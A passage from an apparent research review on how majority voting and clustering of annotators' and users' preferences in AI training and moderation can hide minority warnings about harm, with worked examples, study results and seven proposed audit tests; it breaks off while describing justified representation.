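Suppose a chatbot recommends ibuprofen for headaches, and its developer asks 1,000 users to choose between a short answer and a longer one that warns people with kidney disease not to take it. The 950 users without kidney disease choose the short answer, which saves them a little time, worth 1 point to each. The 50 with kidney disease choose the warning, so the vote is 950 to 50 however much they would lose without it. If each of them would lose 100 points, the short answer gives the 950 users a total of 950 points,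 while the other 50 lose 5,000. If each would lose only 2 points, because their doctors have already told them about the risk, the 50 lose a total of 100.

Asking the same people again may not reveal how much more they value one improvement than another. Gölz and colleagues note that if a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, enough repeated comparisons would show how much that person values each response. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) reply in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that people almost always prefer correct spelling to an obvious mistake and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would treat these two improvements as equally important.

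Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing a response. The amounts give a developer some information about stakes, but to put everyone on a common scale, the researchers divide each person's answers by the standard deviation of those answers. If one user has ten times as much at stake as another on every question, the division removes the difference. Without it, people with more money would get more weight.

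### Who recognises a harm

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a group are usually well placed to judge statements that target it, because they would suffer the harm and probably have the most relevant experience. They cite research in which people who knew a community's language made better-informed judgements about gang-related posts than annotators who didn't.

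Outsiders' mistakes are also systematic. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that inexperienced annotators were less sensitive to hate speech against groups they saw as less competent. Recruiting more annotators with the same stereotype would make the majority label more stable but no more accurate.

Annotators' opinions matter, as well as whether they belong to the targeted group. In *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, women and men judged 400 statements about women, and the two groups rated the most extreme ones consistently. How hateful people found a statement was strongly related to whether they agreed with it. A majority is therefore most likely to miss a harm when the statement is not extreme and most annotators agree with it.

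### Early evidence from majority labels

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how closely individual annotators agreed with the majority label. In a sentiment dataset, where annotators rated texts as positive or negative, average agreement was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The gap was statistically significant, but agreement varied much more within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). Because the labels concerned sentiment, the result shows unequal representation but not that anyone missed a harm.

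Fleisig and colleagues tried to predict how the group targeted by an offensive comment would rate it. One part of their system predicts which group a comment targets. Another predicts each annotator's rating from the comment, the annotator's demographics and their answers to a short survey about life online. The system then reports the predicted ratings of annotators in the targeted group.

The system's average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. For comments that the group's members found offensive, the error was 0.80, compared with 0.96 for the text-only model. The system can therefore help to find comments that need a second look, but its estimates of how serious they are will often be wrong. It also relies on the wrong people's ratings when it misidentifies the target group. In a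 check of 100 comments, it named at least one correct group 81 per cent of the time.

### Confident errors about hate speech

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. In the test set, the crowdworkers disagreed on 950 posts. For 405 of these (42.6 per cent), the only dispute was whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. If disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, each pair would account for at most a third.

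The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model, on different forms of the same judgements. One learned to predict the majority label, and another learned to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. The third, based on *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

| What the model learned | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Average confidence when wrong about hateful-or-offensive posts |
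|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Share choosing each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

The model trained on majority labels was often confident when it was wrong about a disputed post. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators could therefore miss many of these posts.

In these accuracy figures, as in *Beyond Majority Voting*, "correct" means matching the majority label, so a model that agreed with the only annotator to recognise a threat would be marked wrong. The method also causes some of the drop in confidence, because averaging outputs that disagree pulls the result towards the middle. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging can obscure minority predictions that the separate outputs had learned.

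With three annotators per post, nobody can tell from the labels alone whether a dissenter noticed something or misread the post. If each annotator independently misread 15 per cent of posts, 38 per cent of posts would get a two-to-one split even if there were no real disagreement. The annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decisions, which helps a little. In 73 per cent of the pairs who labelled a disputed post differently, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. These pairs had probably read the same thing but set different thresholds for the label. The dataset doesn't include annotators' demographics, so it can't show whether the dissenters belonged to the group under attack.

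Small panels also leave out small groups. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the annotators and each post goes to three annotators chosen at random, only 14 per cent of posts reach at least one member of the group. Fewer than 1 per cent reach two or more, the number needed for a majority.

### Losing a good answer and missing a bad one

*Hidden Consensus* examined another loss, which occurs when several answers are acceptable but training keeps only one. Twenty Malaysian participants judged chatbot responses to 107 questions about local life. Three participants saw each question with three responses and marked each response acceptable or not. For 85 questions (79 per cent), at least two responses had majority support. For 44 questions, the top responses were tied, so choosing one winner would have been arbitrary.

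The 79 per cent figure is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the questions would have had at least two responses with majority support. The figure shows that participants found most responses acceptable, but not that the responses represented different cultural outlooks.

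The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. For a question about a village proverb, the winning response gave practical advice. Two of the three participants accepted another response, which explained the proverb as a gentle invitation and not a personal insult. Training on the winner alone would discard that explanation.

Losing a warning is worse than losing one of two good answers, because users may be left with a dangerous answer instead of a good one. In this study, a response that two people accepted and one rejected had majority support, whether the third person disliked its tone or thought it would endanger someone. Random assignment made it more likely that nobody would notice a danger, since a question about a particular region or ethnic group could go to three people from outside it.

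### What grouping would not fix

These studies mostly concern pooling, so they don't show how much a system would lose if it grouped people first. Grouping could prevent some of the losses, but only if the people at risk share a group and the system gives that group's view enough weight.

In the ibuprofen example, an algorithm that clusters users by their answers to other questions won't necessarily group people with kidney disease together. If it scatters them across the clusters, the short answer wins easily in each one. Community Notes can miss shared views about institutions in the same way.

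A group may also be too small to analyse. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, which excluded two Middle Eastern annotators and four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators. If only three randomly chosen annotators saw each post, even a small group with its own cluster would have no labels for most posts.

A model could predict the missing labels, but its accuracy varies between groups. When Fleisig and colleagues' model predicted individual ratings, its average error was 0.69 overall and more than 1.24 for transgender annotators. The error was below 0.66 for non-binary and Native American annotators, so small groups aren't always the hardest to predict.

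Some groups can't be formed because nobody recorded the relevant category. The dataset in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) records disability for the targets of hate speech but not for the annotators. It contains 1,735 entries for targets with cognitive disabilities, yet researchers can't check whether annotators with such disabilities judged those comments differently. Collecting this kind of information may also endanger members of persecuted groups who identify themselves, as Fleisig and colleagues point out.

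Less sensitive questions can replace some of this information. Fleisig and colleagues' model predicted ratings from an annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem about as well as it did from full demographics. But such answers don't show who belongs to the targeted group, so a developer still couldn't tell whether the majority had overruled that group.

A group's combined judgment can hide a warning raised by some of its members, even when the group's records are complete. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) caution that models built around demographic groups can obscure differences within those groups. For example, if a post threatens Muslim women, Muslim men may miss the threat and outvote the women.

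### Has grouping ever rescued a warning?

Few studies directly test which harms clustering is most likely to hide. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field report differences between groups without specifying what a fair result would be. *Beyond Majority Voting* tested clusters on hate speech, but it scored them against majority labels, so its results can't show whether clustering recovers minority views that majority voting would hide.

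*Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) is the closest test. Six volunteers labelled 1,120 tweets about Brexit. The target group was three immigrants or students of Muslim background, and the control group was three researchers with a Western background and experience of labelling text. Akhtar and colleagues trained one classifier on each group's majority labels and a third on everyone's labels. They also combined the two group classifiers by flagging a tweet if either of them did.

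The published averages combine results for hateful and other tweets, which hides how much the classifiers differed. The averages match a test set of 168 tweets, 18 of them hateful, with the results below. The researchers didn't test the last row, which follows from the three rows above it.

| Classifier | Hateful tweets found, out of 18 | Other tweets wrongly flagged, out of 150 |
|---|---:|---:|
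| Trained on all six annotators | 11 | 19 |
| Trained on the control group | 1 | 3 |
| Trained on the target group | 17 | 25 |
| Flags a tweet if either group's classifier does | 17 | 26 |
| Flags a tweet only if both groups' classifiers do | 1 | 2 |

Grouping found six hateful tweets that pooling missed, but only because one group's judgement was enough to label a tweet hateful. Requiring both groups to agree would have found one hateful tweet instead of 17. This is a serious problem for any system that publishes a warning only when different groups endorse it.

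The test is too small to settle much, with only 18 hateful tweets and three people in each group. The target group also agreed with each other more than the control group did, so their classifier may have done better partly because its training labels were more consistent. The count of false alarms is uncertain too. If the test labels came from all six annotators, a tweet that only the three target annotators considered hateful wouldn't have had a majority, and flagging it could have counted as a false alarm.

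Akhtar and colleagues also grouped annotators by their answers, in experiments first published in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection* (2020). They tried every way of dividing the annotators in two and kept the division in which each group agreed internally but disagreed most with the other. Flagging a tweet as racist if either group's classifier did so raised the share of racist tweets found from 19 to 61 per cent, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 85 to 53 per cent. The same rule found more sexist and homophobic tweets, also with more false alarms.

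A pooled classifier would also catch more hate speech if its developer lowered the threshold for flagging a post. To show that grouping the annotators helped, researchers would have to compare the methods at the same number of false alarms.

### A warning or a veto?

A minority can be wrong about a harm, or can claim harm to stop something it merely dislikes. If any group can block a post, it may silence people who belong to a minority themselves. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive when researchers told them about the dialect or the author's probable race. An annotator without that information could mistakenly report harm and cause a Black user's harmless post to be removed. Muhumuza and colleagues raise a similar concern about reclaimed slurs.

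Whether to act on an uncertain warning depends on both the stakes and the chance that it is right. In the first version of the ibuprofen example, including the warning loses the majority 950 points but prevents a loss of 5,000 for the minority if the danger is real. The warning is worth including if the chance of real danger is above 950 / 5,000, or 19 per cent. In the second version, it prevents a loss of at most 100 points, so it isn't worth including even if it is certainly right. A rule that lets the 50 users block the short answer would include the warning in both versions.

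Designers sometimes make it easier for warnings to count without letting any one person decide the outcome. *Beyond Majority Voting* used hate-speech data in several African languages, where the original researchers had labelled a post "hate" if its four annotators split two to two. A post therefore needed at least two "hate" votes to get that label.

A designer can distinguish a warning from a veto by asking objectors who would be hurt and how. A doctor can check a claim that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease. If a phrase in a post is a coded threat, other members of the targeted group should be able to explain its meaning without seeing the first person's answer. Outsiders can then read the explanation and judge the post again. If many change their minds, the original majority probably lacked information. If they don't, the dispute may be about values, or they may not believe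 the explanation.

Changing the target also helps show whether people apply the same standard. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) describes research in which people with more anti-Black prejudice tended to invoke free speech when the target of hate speech was Black, and were less likely to see a hate crime. Someone who defends free speech on principle would defend it whatever the target, not only when the target is Black. The same check works on people who object to the speech. They should find an equivalent attack on another group harmful too, unless they can explain why the danger is different.

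Gathering this evidence can harm the people it is meant to protect. Muhumuza and colleagues want members of targeted communities to help judge hateful posts, but warn about the effects of repeated exposure to slurs and threats. They say such work should be voluntary and properly paid, with clear content warnings and mental-health support.

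## How can the loss be measured?

An audit of a grouping method compares what people said with what reached the final result. It can follow the data through the system in seven tests, from the people who drop out before grouping to the harms that nobody stops. Most of the tests need each person's answers, so the designer has to keep them.

An invented consultation shows how the tests work. A health service asks 1,000 patients to vote on 20 statements about appointments. Ten are about opening hours: 600 patients want evening appointments and 400 want mornings, and each side approves of five statements and rejects the other five. The other ten propose uses of phone calls, such as confirming appointments. Fifty deaf patients reject all ten of these, and everyone else approves of them all. Thirty of the deaf patients want evenings and 20 want mornings.

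The service sets its software to find two clusters, which turn out to be the 600 and the 400. The service adopts any statement whose two approval rates multiply to more than 0.7. Only the ten phone statements pass, each with 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. Nobody skips a statement or votes by mistake, so the loss is easier to find than it would be in real data.

### Test 1: who dropped out before grouping?

For each group of interest, the auditor divides the number of people removed by the number who started. Suppose 1,120 patients, 70 of them deaf, started the survey, and the service removed 120 for casting too few votes. If 20 of those removed were deaf, the removal rate is 29 per cent for deaf patients and 10 per cent for everyone else. No later test can correct this gap, because the clusters contain only the people who remain.

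Filters for careless annotators need the same check. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) examined three common methods that look for unusual labelling, and found that they can remove annotators who hold minority opinions but aren't spammers. The filters also missed many spammers, because most spammers' labels were distributed much like those of good annotators. They worked best when they removed only a small percentage of annotators.

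Some projects have filtered out annotators for disagreeing. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose creators excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the others. For its image-safety dataset, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) flagged raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, because someone who always gives that answer could pass the attention checks. A sincere rater who sees little harm could also be flagged, so the researchers reviewed each flagged person's work by hand, and substantive written comments could be a reason to keep it.

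*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports removing more than 350 annotators who failed multiple quality or performance checks. The checks included attention tests and requests to explain a choice in writing, which depend less on a person's opinions. The number removed doesn't show whether these annotators answered differently from those who remained. To find out, an auditor has to compare the two groups' answers on items that both judged.

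In Polis, the auditor should also separate the votes participants cast from the "agree" vote the software automatically records for each statement's author. *It Takes Three to Converse* predicted authors' opinions of their own statements from their other votes, and predicted disagreement for 18.5 per cent of the 6,980 statements it could score. The auditor should also check the sign of the votes, because the Polis database stores "agree" as −1 while the exported files store it as 1.

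A removal rate can't include people who never heard about the consultation or chose not to join. For them, the auditor needs outside figures, such as the number of deaf patients registered with the service.

### Test 2: how well does each method predict people's answers?

The auditor hides some of each person's answers, fits a pooled model, a group model and an individual model to the rest, and uses each model to predict the hidden answers. In the invented consultation, the pooled model predicts the overall majority vote, the group model predicts the majority vote in the person's cluster, and the individual model predicts from the person's own votes on similar statements.

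| Model | All patients | Hearing patients | Deaf patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled | 77.5% | 80% | 30% |
| Two clusters | 97.5% | 100% | 50% |
| Individual | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clustering is almost perfect when judged by the average, but it gets all of deaf patients' votes on phone calls wrong, even though it gets all of their votes on opening hours right.

If the service hasn't recorded who is deaf, the auditor can rank people by the model's accuracy for them and report the average for the worst-served 5 per cent. But some people will rank low by chance. Even if the model had an 80 per cent chance of predicting each answer correctly, the lowest-ranked 5 per cent would average about 52 per cent with ten hidden answers per person. The auditor can avoid this error by using half of each person's hidden answers to find the worst-served people and the other half to measure the model's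 accuracy for them.

All three models have to predict the same answers from the same people, unlike in the comparison by Shashidhar and colleagues. It also helps to compare the real groups with random groups of the same sizes, a control that *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) suggests. If the random groups improve predictions as much as the real ones, the improvement does not come from how people were grouped.

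The score should compare each prediction with the person's own answer, not with the group's most common answer. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* warns that its training data keep a group's most popular option and reject all the others, including options that a large minority chose.

Individual models rarely do as well with real people, because each person supplies so little data. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) estimated what affected people's ratings of jokes, using a median of 70 ratings per person. Its estimates had a split-half reliability of only 0.26, where 1 would mean that estimates from one half of a person's answers perfectly matched estimates from the other half. If an individual model does no better than a group model, the group may describe its members well, or the individual model may have too few answers to learn from.

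Prediction errors also don't show how much an answer matters. A wrong guess about someone's preferred opening hours counts the same as a wrong guess about whether they can use the phone.

### Test 3: is there a pattern in the remaining disagreement?

The total variance within clusters shows how much disagreement the averages leave out, but not whether the dissenters share a view. To find out, the auditor can shuffle each statement's votes among the members of a cluster. This keeps each statement's approval rate but breaks any link between a person's votes on different statements.

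In the cluster of 600, 30 people reject at least five of the ten phone statements. If the rejections were shuffled across the cluster, only about one shuffle in 26 would produce even one such person. Finding 30 is strong evidence that the same people keep dissenting, but it doesn't prove that they form a distinct group, because some people reject most proposals of any kind. To tell the difference, the auditor has to read the statements they rejected. A minority that dissents on only one statement leaves no pattern across statements, so detecting it takes repeated questions.

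A different shuffle tests whether the groups explain disagreement. The auditor randomly reassigns people to groups of the same sizes, then compares disagreement within the real groups and the random ones. This works for demographic groups, but clusters found in the same answers will nearly always show less disagreement than random groups, so they need to be tested on answers that weren't used to form them. Axes need the same caution, since a meaningless second axis still accounted for half the variance when Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled Community Notes ratings.

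Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, applied this second kind of shuffle to four datasets about toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. They measured polarisation by whether the ratings of a comment form separate peaks, from 0 for a single peak to 1 for strongly separated ones. In an example they simulated, polarisation is 0.62 among all annotators but 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so gender explains much of the split. Their score for a group is

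(P_g − P_r) / (1 − P_r),

where P_g is the average polarisation inside the group and P_r is the average inside random groups of matching size. By this formula, a negative score means that the group is more united than chance would predict. The paper's explanation gives the signs the opposite meaning, so an auditor would do better to report P_g and P_r separately.

The researchers also warn against combining comments before measuring polarisation. If women rate one comment as toxic and men rate another as toxic, their ratings may look identical once the comments are combined, which hides the disagreement.

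They conclude that about 20 annotators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate. That may be too few for a small group, because the measure needs at least three ratings from a group, and 20 annotators chosen at random include on average only one member of a 5 per cent group. With five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarised in every possible subgroup of three or more, so no way of grouping those annotators could have explained the disagreement.

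### Test 4: which decisions depend on the settings?

The auditor reruns the clustering with different random starts, numbers of clusters and samples of people, then lists every decision that changes. In the invented consultation, setting the software to three clusters gives the deaf patients their own cluster. Each phone statement then scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, so the service adopts nothing, which changes ten of its 20 decisions.

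To resample, the auditor draws 1,000 people at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats. The number of deaf patients in each sample would usually fall between 36 and 64. If a decision changes from sample to sample, it depends on a few people, and the service shouldn't present it as settled.

Varying only the random start can make clusters look more stable than they are. *It Takes Three to Converse* found that six different starts gave identical Polis groups in 97.8 per cent of cases. Yet the number of groups Polis reports often differs from the number a fresh calculation gives, because Polis also builds on its own earlier results.

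Clustering can give a stable result and still miss a group. With two clusters, separating evenings from mornings fits the votes best, so software that tries many starting points and keeps the best fit will fail to identify the deaf patients as a group every time.

### Test 5: how large must a minority be before the system finds it?

The auditor can plant a minority whose members and opinions are known, then see whether the system recovers it:

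1. Choose 1 per cent of participants at random, and decide what view they will share on a set of items.
2. Change their answers on those items to match the view. Leave their missing answers missing, and add as much inconsistency as real people show when they answer twice.
3. Run the whole system again, including any filters.
4. Record whether most of the planted people end up in one cluster where they are the majority, and whether the final result reflects their view.
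5. Repeat this at least 100 times, then do the same with 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of participants.

The auditor plots the percentage of runs that recovered the minority's view against the size of the minority. With 100 runs per size, a recovery rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ±10 points. A second curve, for planted people whose changed answers are random, shows how often the system reports a shared minority view where none exists.

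The system fails if the curve stays low at minority sizes the system is supposed to protect. When the deaf patients' view is planted in the invented consultation, a system with two clusters recovers it in none of the runs, even when the minority is 20 per cent of participants. A minority of that size would have to dissent on 16 statements, and a 5 per cent minority on 51, before isolating it fitted the votes better than separating evenings from mornings. With three clusters, the best fit isolates the minority at every size. Real answers contain gaps and mistakes, so the curve would normally rise more gradually.

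A developer can run the same test on a reward model by reversing some annotators' choices on one kind of prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues found the 20 per cent threshold for film reviews by varying a minority's size in this way.

The curve describes only the minority that the auditor invented. A real minority may hold a milder view, or belong mostly to one cluster rather than being spread at random. Planting both mild and strong views, some concentrated in one cluster and some spread out, gives a better idea of how much the curve could vary.

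### Test 6: how many people approve of nothing on the list?

The unrepresented share is the percentage of people who approve of none of the selected items:

U = 100 × (people who approve of no selected item) / (all people).

For the ten phone statements that the service adopted, U is 5 per cent overall, zero among hearing patients and 100 per cent among deaf patients. If the service also adopts a statement about evening appointments, U falls to 2 per cent overall and 40 per cent among deaf patients. But the 30 deaf patients who now count as represented still can't use the phone. Patients count as represented under U if they approve of any adopted statement, even if it doesn't meet their greatest need.

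In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) calculated U for everyone and for five political groups, then reported the median group's value. They preferred the median because one very badly served group can't distort it. That is a drawback in an audit of minority losses, because the median can hide the groups that lose most. If the groups' unrepresented shares are 2, 3, 4, 40 and 100 per cent, the median is 4 per cent, so the auditor should publish all five shares.

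What counts as a high share of unrepresented people depends on the question. When Hafid and colleagues picked five opinions at random, they left under 5 per cent of people unrepresented on some questions about protests and over 20 per cent on others. The auditor can repeat this random selection many times and check whether the system's list leaves fewer people unrepresented.

Missing votes are another problem. Participants in the protest survey voted on only a few opinions each, and a model estimated how likely they were to approve of the rest. The researchers counted any probability above 0.5 as approval. Someone with an independent 49 per cent chance of approving of each of five selected opinions would therefore count as unrepresented, despite having a 97 per cent chance of approving of at least one. Hafid and colleagues found similar overall results on a second dataset with no missing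 votes, but an individual group's share could still be wrong. The simplest remedy is to ask everyone to vote on the final list, which is usually short.

### Test 7: whose warnings does the system miss?

For harms, the auditor asks people who might be affected and people who wouldn't be to judge the same items, then calculates a miss rate for each panel:

miss rate = (items the panel flagged but the system allowed) / (items the panel flagged).

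Suppose the health service also tests a chatbot, and two panels of patients check 200 of its answers. The deaf panel flags 20, including some that tell people with chest pain to phone for help without offering another way to get it. The system allows 12 of these 20, a miss rate of 60 per cent. The hearing panel also flags 20 answers, and the system allows one, a miss rate of 5 per cent. With only 20 flagged answers, the 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of about ±21 points, but the gap between the panels is far too large to be due to chance.

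The auditor should report false alarms alongside missed warnings, since a system that blocked all 200 answers would have a miss rate of zero. Comparing both panels with an independent standard also helps. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) plots precision and recall for each demographic group against the judgements of expert raters. Recall is the share of the experts' violations that a group's ratings catch, and precision is the share of the group's flags that the experts confirm. Plotting both at every level of severity shows whether one group misses more violations or just uses the rating scale differently. Low precision doesn't prove that the panel was wrong, however, because experts who have never depended on text messages may themselves miss the danger to deaf patients.

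If the auditor can't recheck everything, items that the system labelled safe over someone's objection are a good place to start. In the test data that Muhumuza and colleagues used, annotators disagreed about 278 of the 782 posts labelled normal. A smaller random sample of the posts that every annotator accepted also needs checking, because the original annotators may not have included anyone who would recognise a threat.

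### How many people does an audit need?

At 50 per cent approval, the 95 per cent margin of error for n randomly chosen people is about

±1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

The table applies this formula to small groups in a sample of 1,000. The last column uses *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which participants cast 38,252 votes. Even if all the votes had been cast on the 275 statements that remained after moderation, each statement would have received only about 139 votes on average.

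| Group's share | People in a sample of 1,000 | Margin of error | Group's expected votes per statement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10 | ±31 points | 1 |
| 2% | 20 | ±22 points | 3 |
| 5% | 50 | ±14 points | 7 |
| 10% | 100 | ±10 points | 14 |
| 20% | 200 | ±7 points | 28 |

If four of a group's seven voters approve of a statement, the group's true approval could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. So even if Huang and colleagues had recorded who belonged to a 5 per cent group, they could have missed its strong opposition to any single statement. Combining statements on the same subject would help, as long as the group's members answer them similarly.

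Margins of error account only for random chance in who gets sampled. If the 50 deaf patients in a survey are mostly young and use the internet a lot, they may not represent deaf patients in general, and a larger sample with the same skew may not either.

Reducing the margin to ±5 points takes about 385 people from the group. If the group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random sample would need 7,700 people to include that many, so recruiting directly from the group is usually much cheaper.

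### Collecting more answers where models fail

A language model can help researchers decide whom to recruit. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, had a model rate every text and then collected ratings from a small random sample of people. A second model learned which demographic groups the first one predicted badly, and the method sampled more people from those groups. It then gave less weight to ratings from people it had been more likely to select, so the extra sampling didn't bias the results.

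The test used ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with 200 human ratings per trial. The language model did worst for people aged 50 and over. The table compares targeted sampling with uniform sampling, which corrects the model's estimates in a similar way but selects people at random.

| Task and sampling method | Ratings from people aged 50+ | Error for people aged 50+ | Average error over three age groups |
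|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Politeness, uniform | 9.2 | 13.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Politeness, targeted | 12.2 | 11.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Offensiveness, uniform | 21.6 | 5.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Offensiveness, targeted | 25.8 | 5.2 points | 6.0 points |

Targeting helped older people slightly but made the average worse. On offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. Having human ratings mattered much more than how the researchers distributed them. Without correction from human ratings, the language model's error on offensiveness for people aged 50 and over was at least 24 points.

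The method doesn't necessarily favour small groups. On offensiveness, it collected an average of 6.8 ratings from Black annotators, compared with 9.0 under uniform sampling, because it allocated ratings by the model's predicted errors, not group size. It also can't distinguish large errors caused by a poor model of a group from those caused by disagreement within the group. In simulations with a 10 per cent minority, targeting beat uniform sampling only when the budget for human ratings was at least 20 per cent, since the method needs ratings to learn where the errors are.

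*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to find cases for human review, which is to count how often a model gives an item a label that none of its human annotators chose. The larger of the four models tested were more confident in these labels than the smaller ones, so a confidence threshold could fail to flag them. The researchers suggest sending uncertain or divergent cases to the reviewers whose judgements the model is least likely to reproduce.

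These counts aren't comparable between datasets with different numbers of annotators. In a dataset with about 32 annotators per text, people used 92 per cent of the available labels on the average text. In one with five or six, they used 58 per cent. If a model picked labels at random, 8 per cent of its labels in the first dataset would therefore be ones that no annotator chose, compared with 42 per cent in the second.

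### Searching for groups that nobody has named

All these comparisons between groups require someone to define the groups. In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) looked for minority perspectives without defining groups first. They trained models to predict each annotator's labels from the text and the annotator's identifier, then clustered the models' internal representations. They used political leaning and education only afterwards, to see who was in each cluster.

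In one dataset, 784 annotators judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. The best-performing method found 19 clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.53. In 37 per cent of the clusters, the mix of political leanings differed from the mix in the whole dataset by at least ten points. Another way of simplifying the same representations gave a silhouette score of 0.54, but only 15 per cent of its clusters differed that much. Two sets of clusters can therefore be about equally well separated but give quite different impressions of who disagrees.

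The number of clusters also varied with the settings, from five to 19 across 18 combinations of model and simplification method. Nine combinations produced 19 clusters, which may have been the maximum the search allowed.

An auditor can use clusters like these to decide what to investigate. Each point represents one annotator's response to one text, so the same person may appear in several clusters, and a cluster may reflect a topic instead of a group of people. Chance alone can also make a small cluster differ from the whole dataset by ten points. A cluster is more convincing evidence of a shared view if the same people also differ from other annotators on new texts, and if they recognise the view as their own when someone describes it to them.

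### False discoveries

Testing many groups makes false positives likely. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, ten independent tests have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, and 40 tests have an 87 per cent chance. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compared how much the members of ten demographic groups agreed with each other and with outsiders. The ratio of these two figures was significant for four groups, but only the result for Black raters remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

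Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With 20 groups, the first threshold is 0.0025.

The p-values also have to be sound. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) shuffles raters' demographics and counts how often the shuffled data give a more extreme result than the real data. With only 99 shuffles, an auditor can't get a convincing p-value below about 0.01, so no group could pass the 0.0025 threshold. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found a full shuffling test too slow and instead tested whether a group's score differed from the average score of random groups. With enough random groups, even a trivial difference can be significant in such a test. Their largest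 score, for transgender annotators, rests on only 31 annotations.

Correcting for multiple tests makes small groups harder to protect, because their differences must be larger to count as significant. If a group of 50 people has an expected approval rate of 50 per cent, its observed rate must differ by about 14 percentage points to be significant in a single test, and by about 21 to pass the first of 20 corrected tests. One compromise is to search for differences in half the data, choose a few groups, and test only those in the other half or in a new sample. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* uses its p-values to rank results for further study, not as proof. A credible report that a chatbot could leave someone without emergency help should be checked even if no statistically significant difference supports it.

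### Privacy

The records that make an audit possible can also identify people. If a clinic has only one deaf patient over 80, a table of votes by age and deafness reveals how that person voted. Comparing separate tables can also reveal a vote. If one table shows 12 objectors among 50 deaf patients and another shows 11 among the 49 of them who use email, anyone who knows which patient doesn't use email can work out that this person objected.

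Hiding results for groups of fewer than, say, ten people reduces the risk, but it removes the smallest minorities from the audit. The service could instead give an independent auditor access to the full records in a secure system and publish only whether each small group's result crossed a limit set in advance. It could also store names separately from answers and delete the link between them after the audit.

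People also need a real choice about whether to disclose who they are. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that targeted sampling places the greatest burden on groups that are often already marginalised, and say that participants should be told this and paid fairly. Those with the most to fear from disclosure may still choose not to identify their group. Their votes then count in the overall figures but not in their group's, so an audit can underestimate the loss to the people most at risk.

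## Which alternatives lose less, and what do they cost?

If an audit finds that grouping hides a minority, the designer can change the groups or choose a method that doesn't need them. The table compares four such methods.

| Method | What it preserves | Data it needs | Whom it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified representation | A place on a short list for any large enough group that shares an approved item | Each person's votes, linked together | Groups below the size threshold |
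| Pairwise calibration | The split of opinion on each pair of responses | Several annotators per pair, who can be anonymous | Minorities too small to change the split much |
| Population-proportional alignment | A share of the chatbot's answers for each response that some people like best | Anonymous comparisons | People who need a particular answer every time |
| Personalisation | Each user's own preferences | Many judgements from each user | Users with little data, and people affected by decisions that everyone shares |

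### A guaranteed place on the list

Justified representation comes from the theory of committee elections. It applies when n people vote to choose a list of k statements. If a group of at least n/k people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them must approve of a statement on the list.

With 100 people and five places on the list, the threshold is 20. If 20 people all approve of the same statement, the list must include a statement that at least one of them approves of. A group of 19 has no such guarantee.

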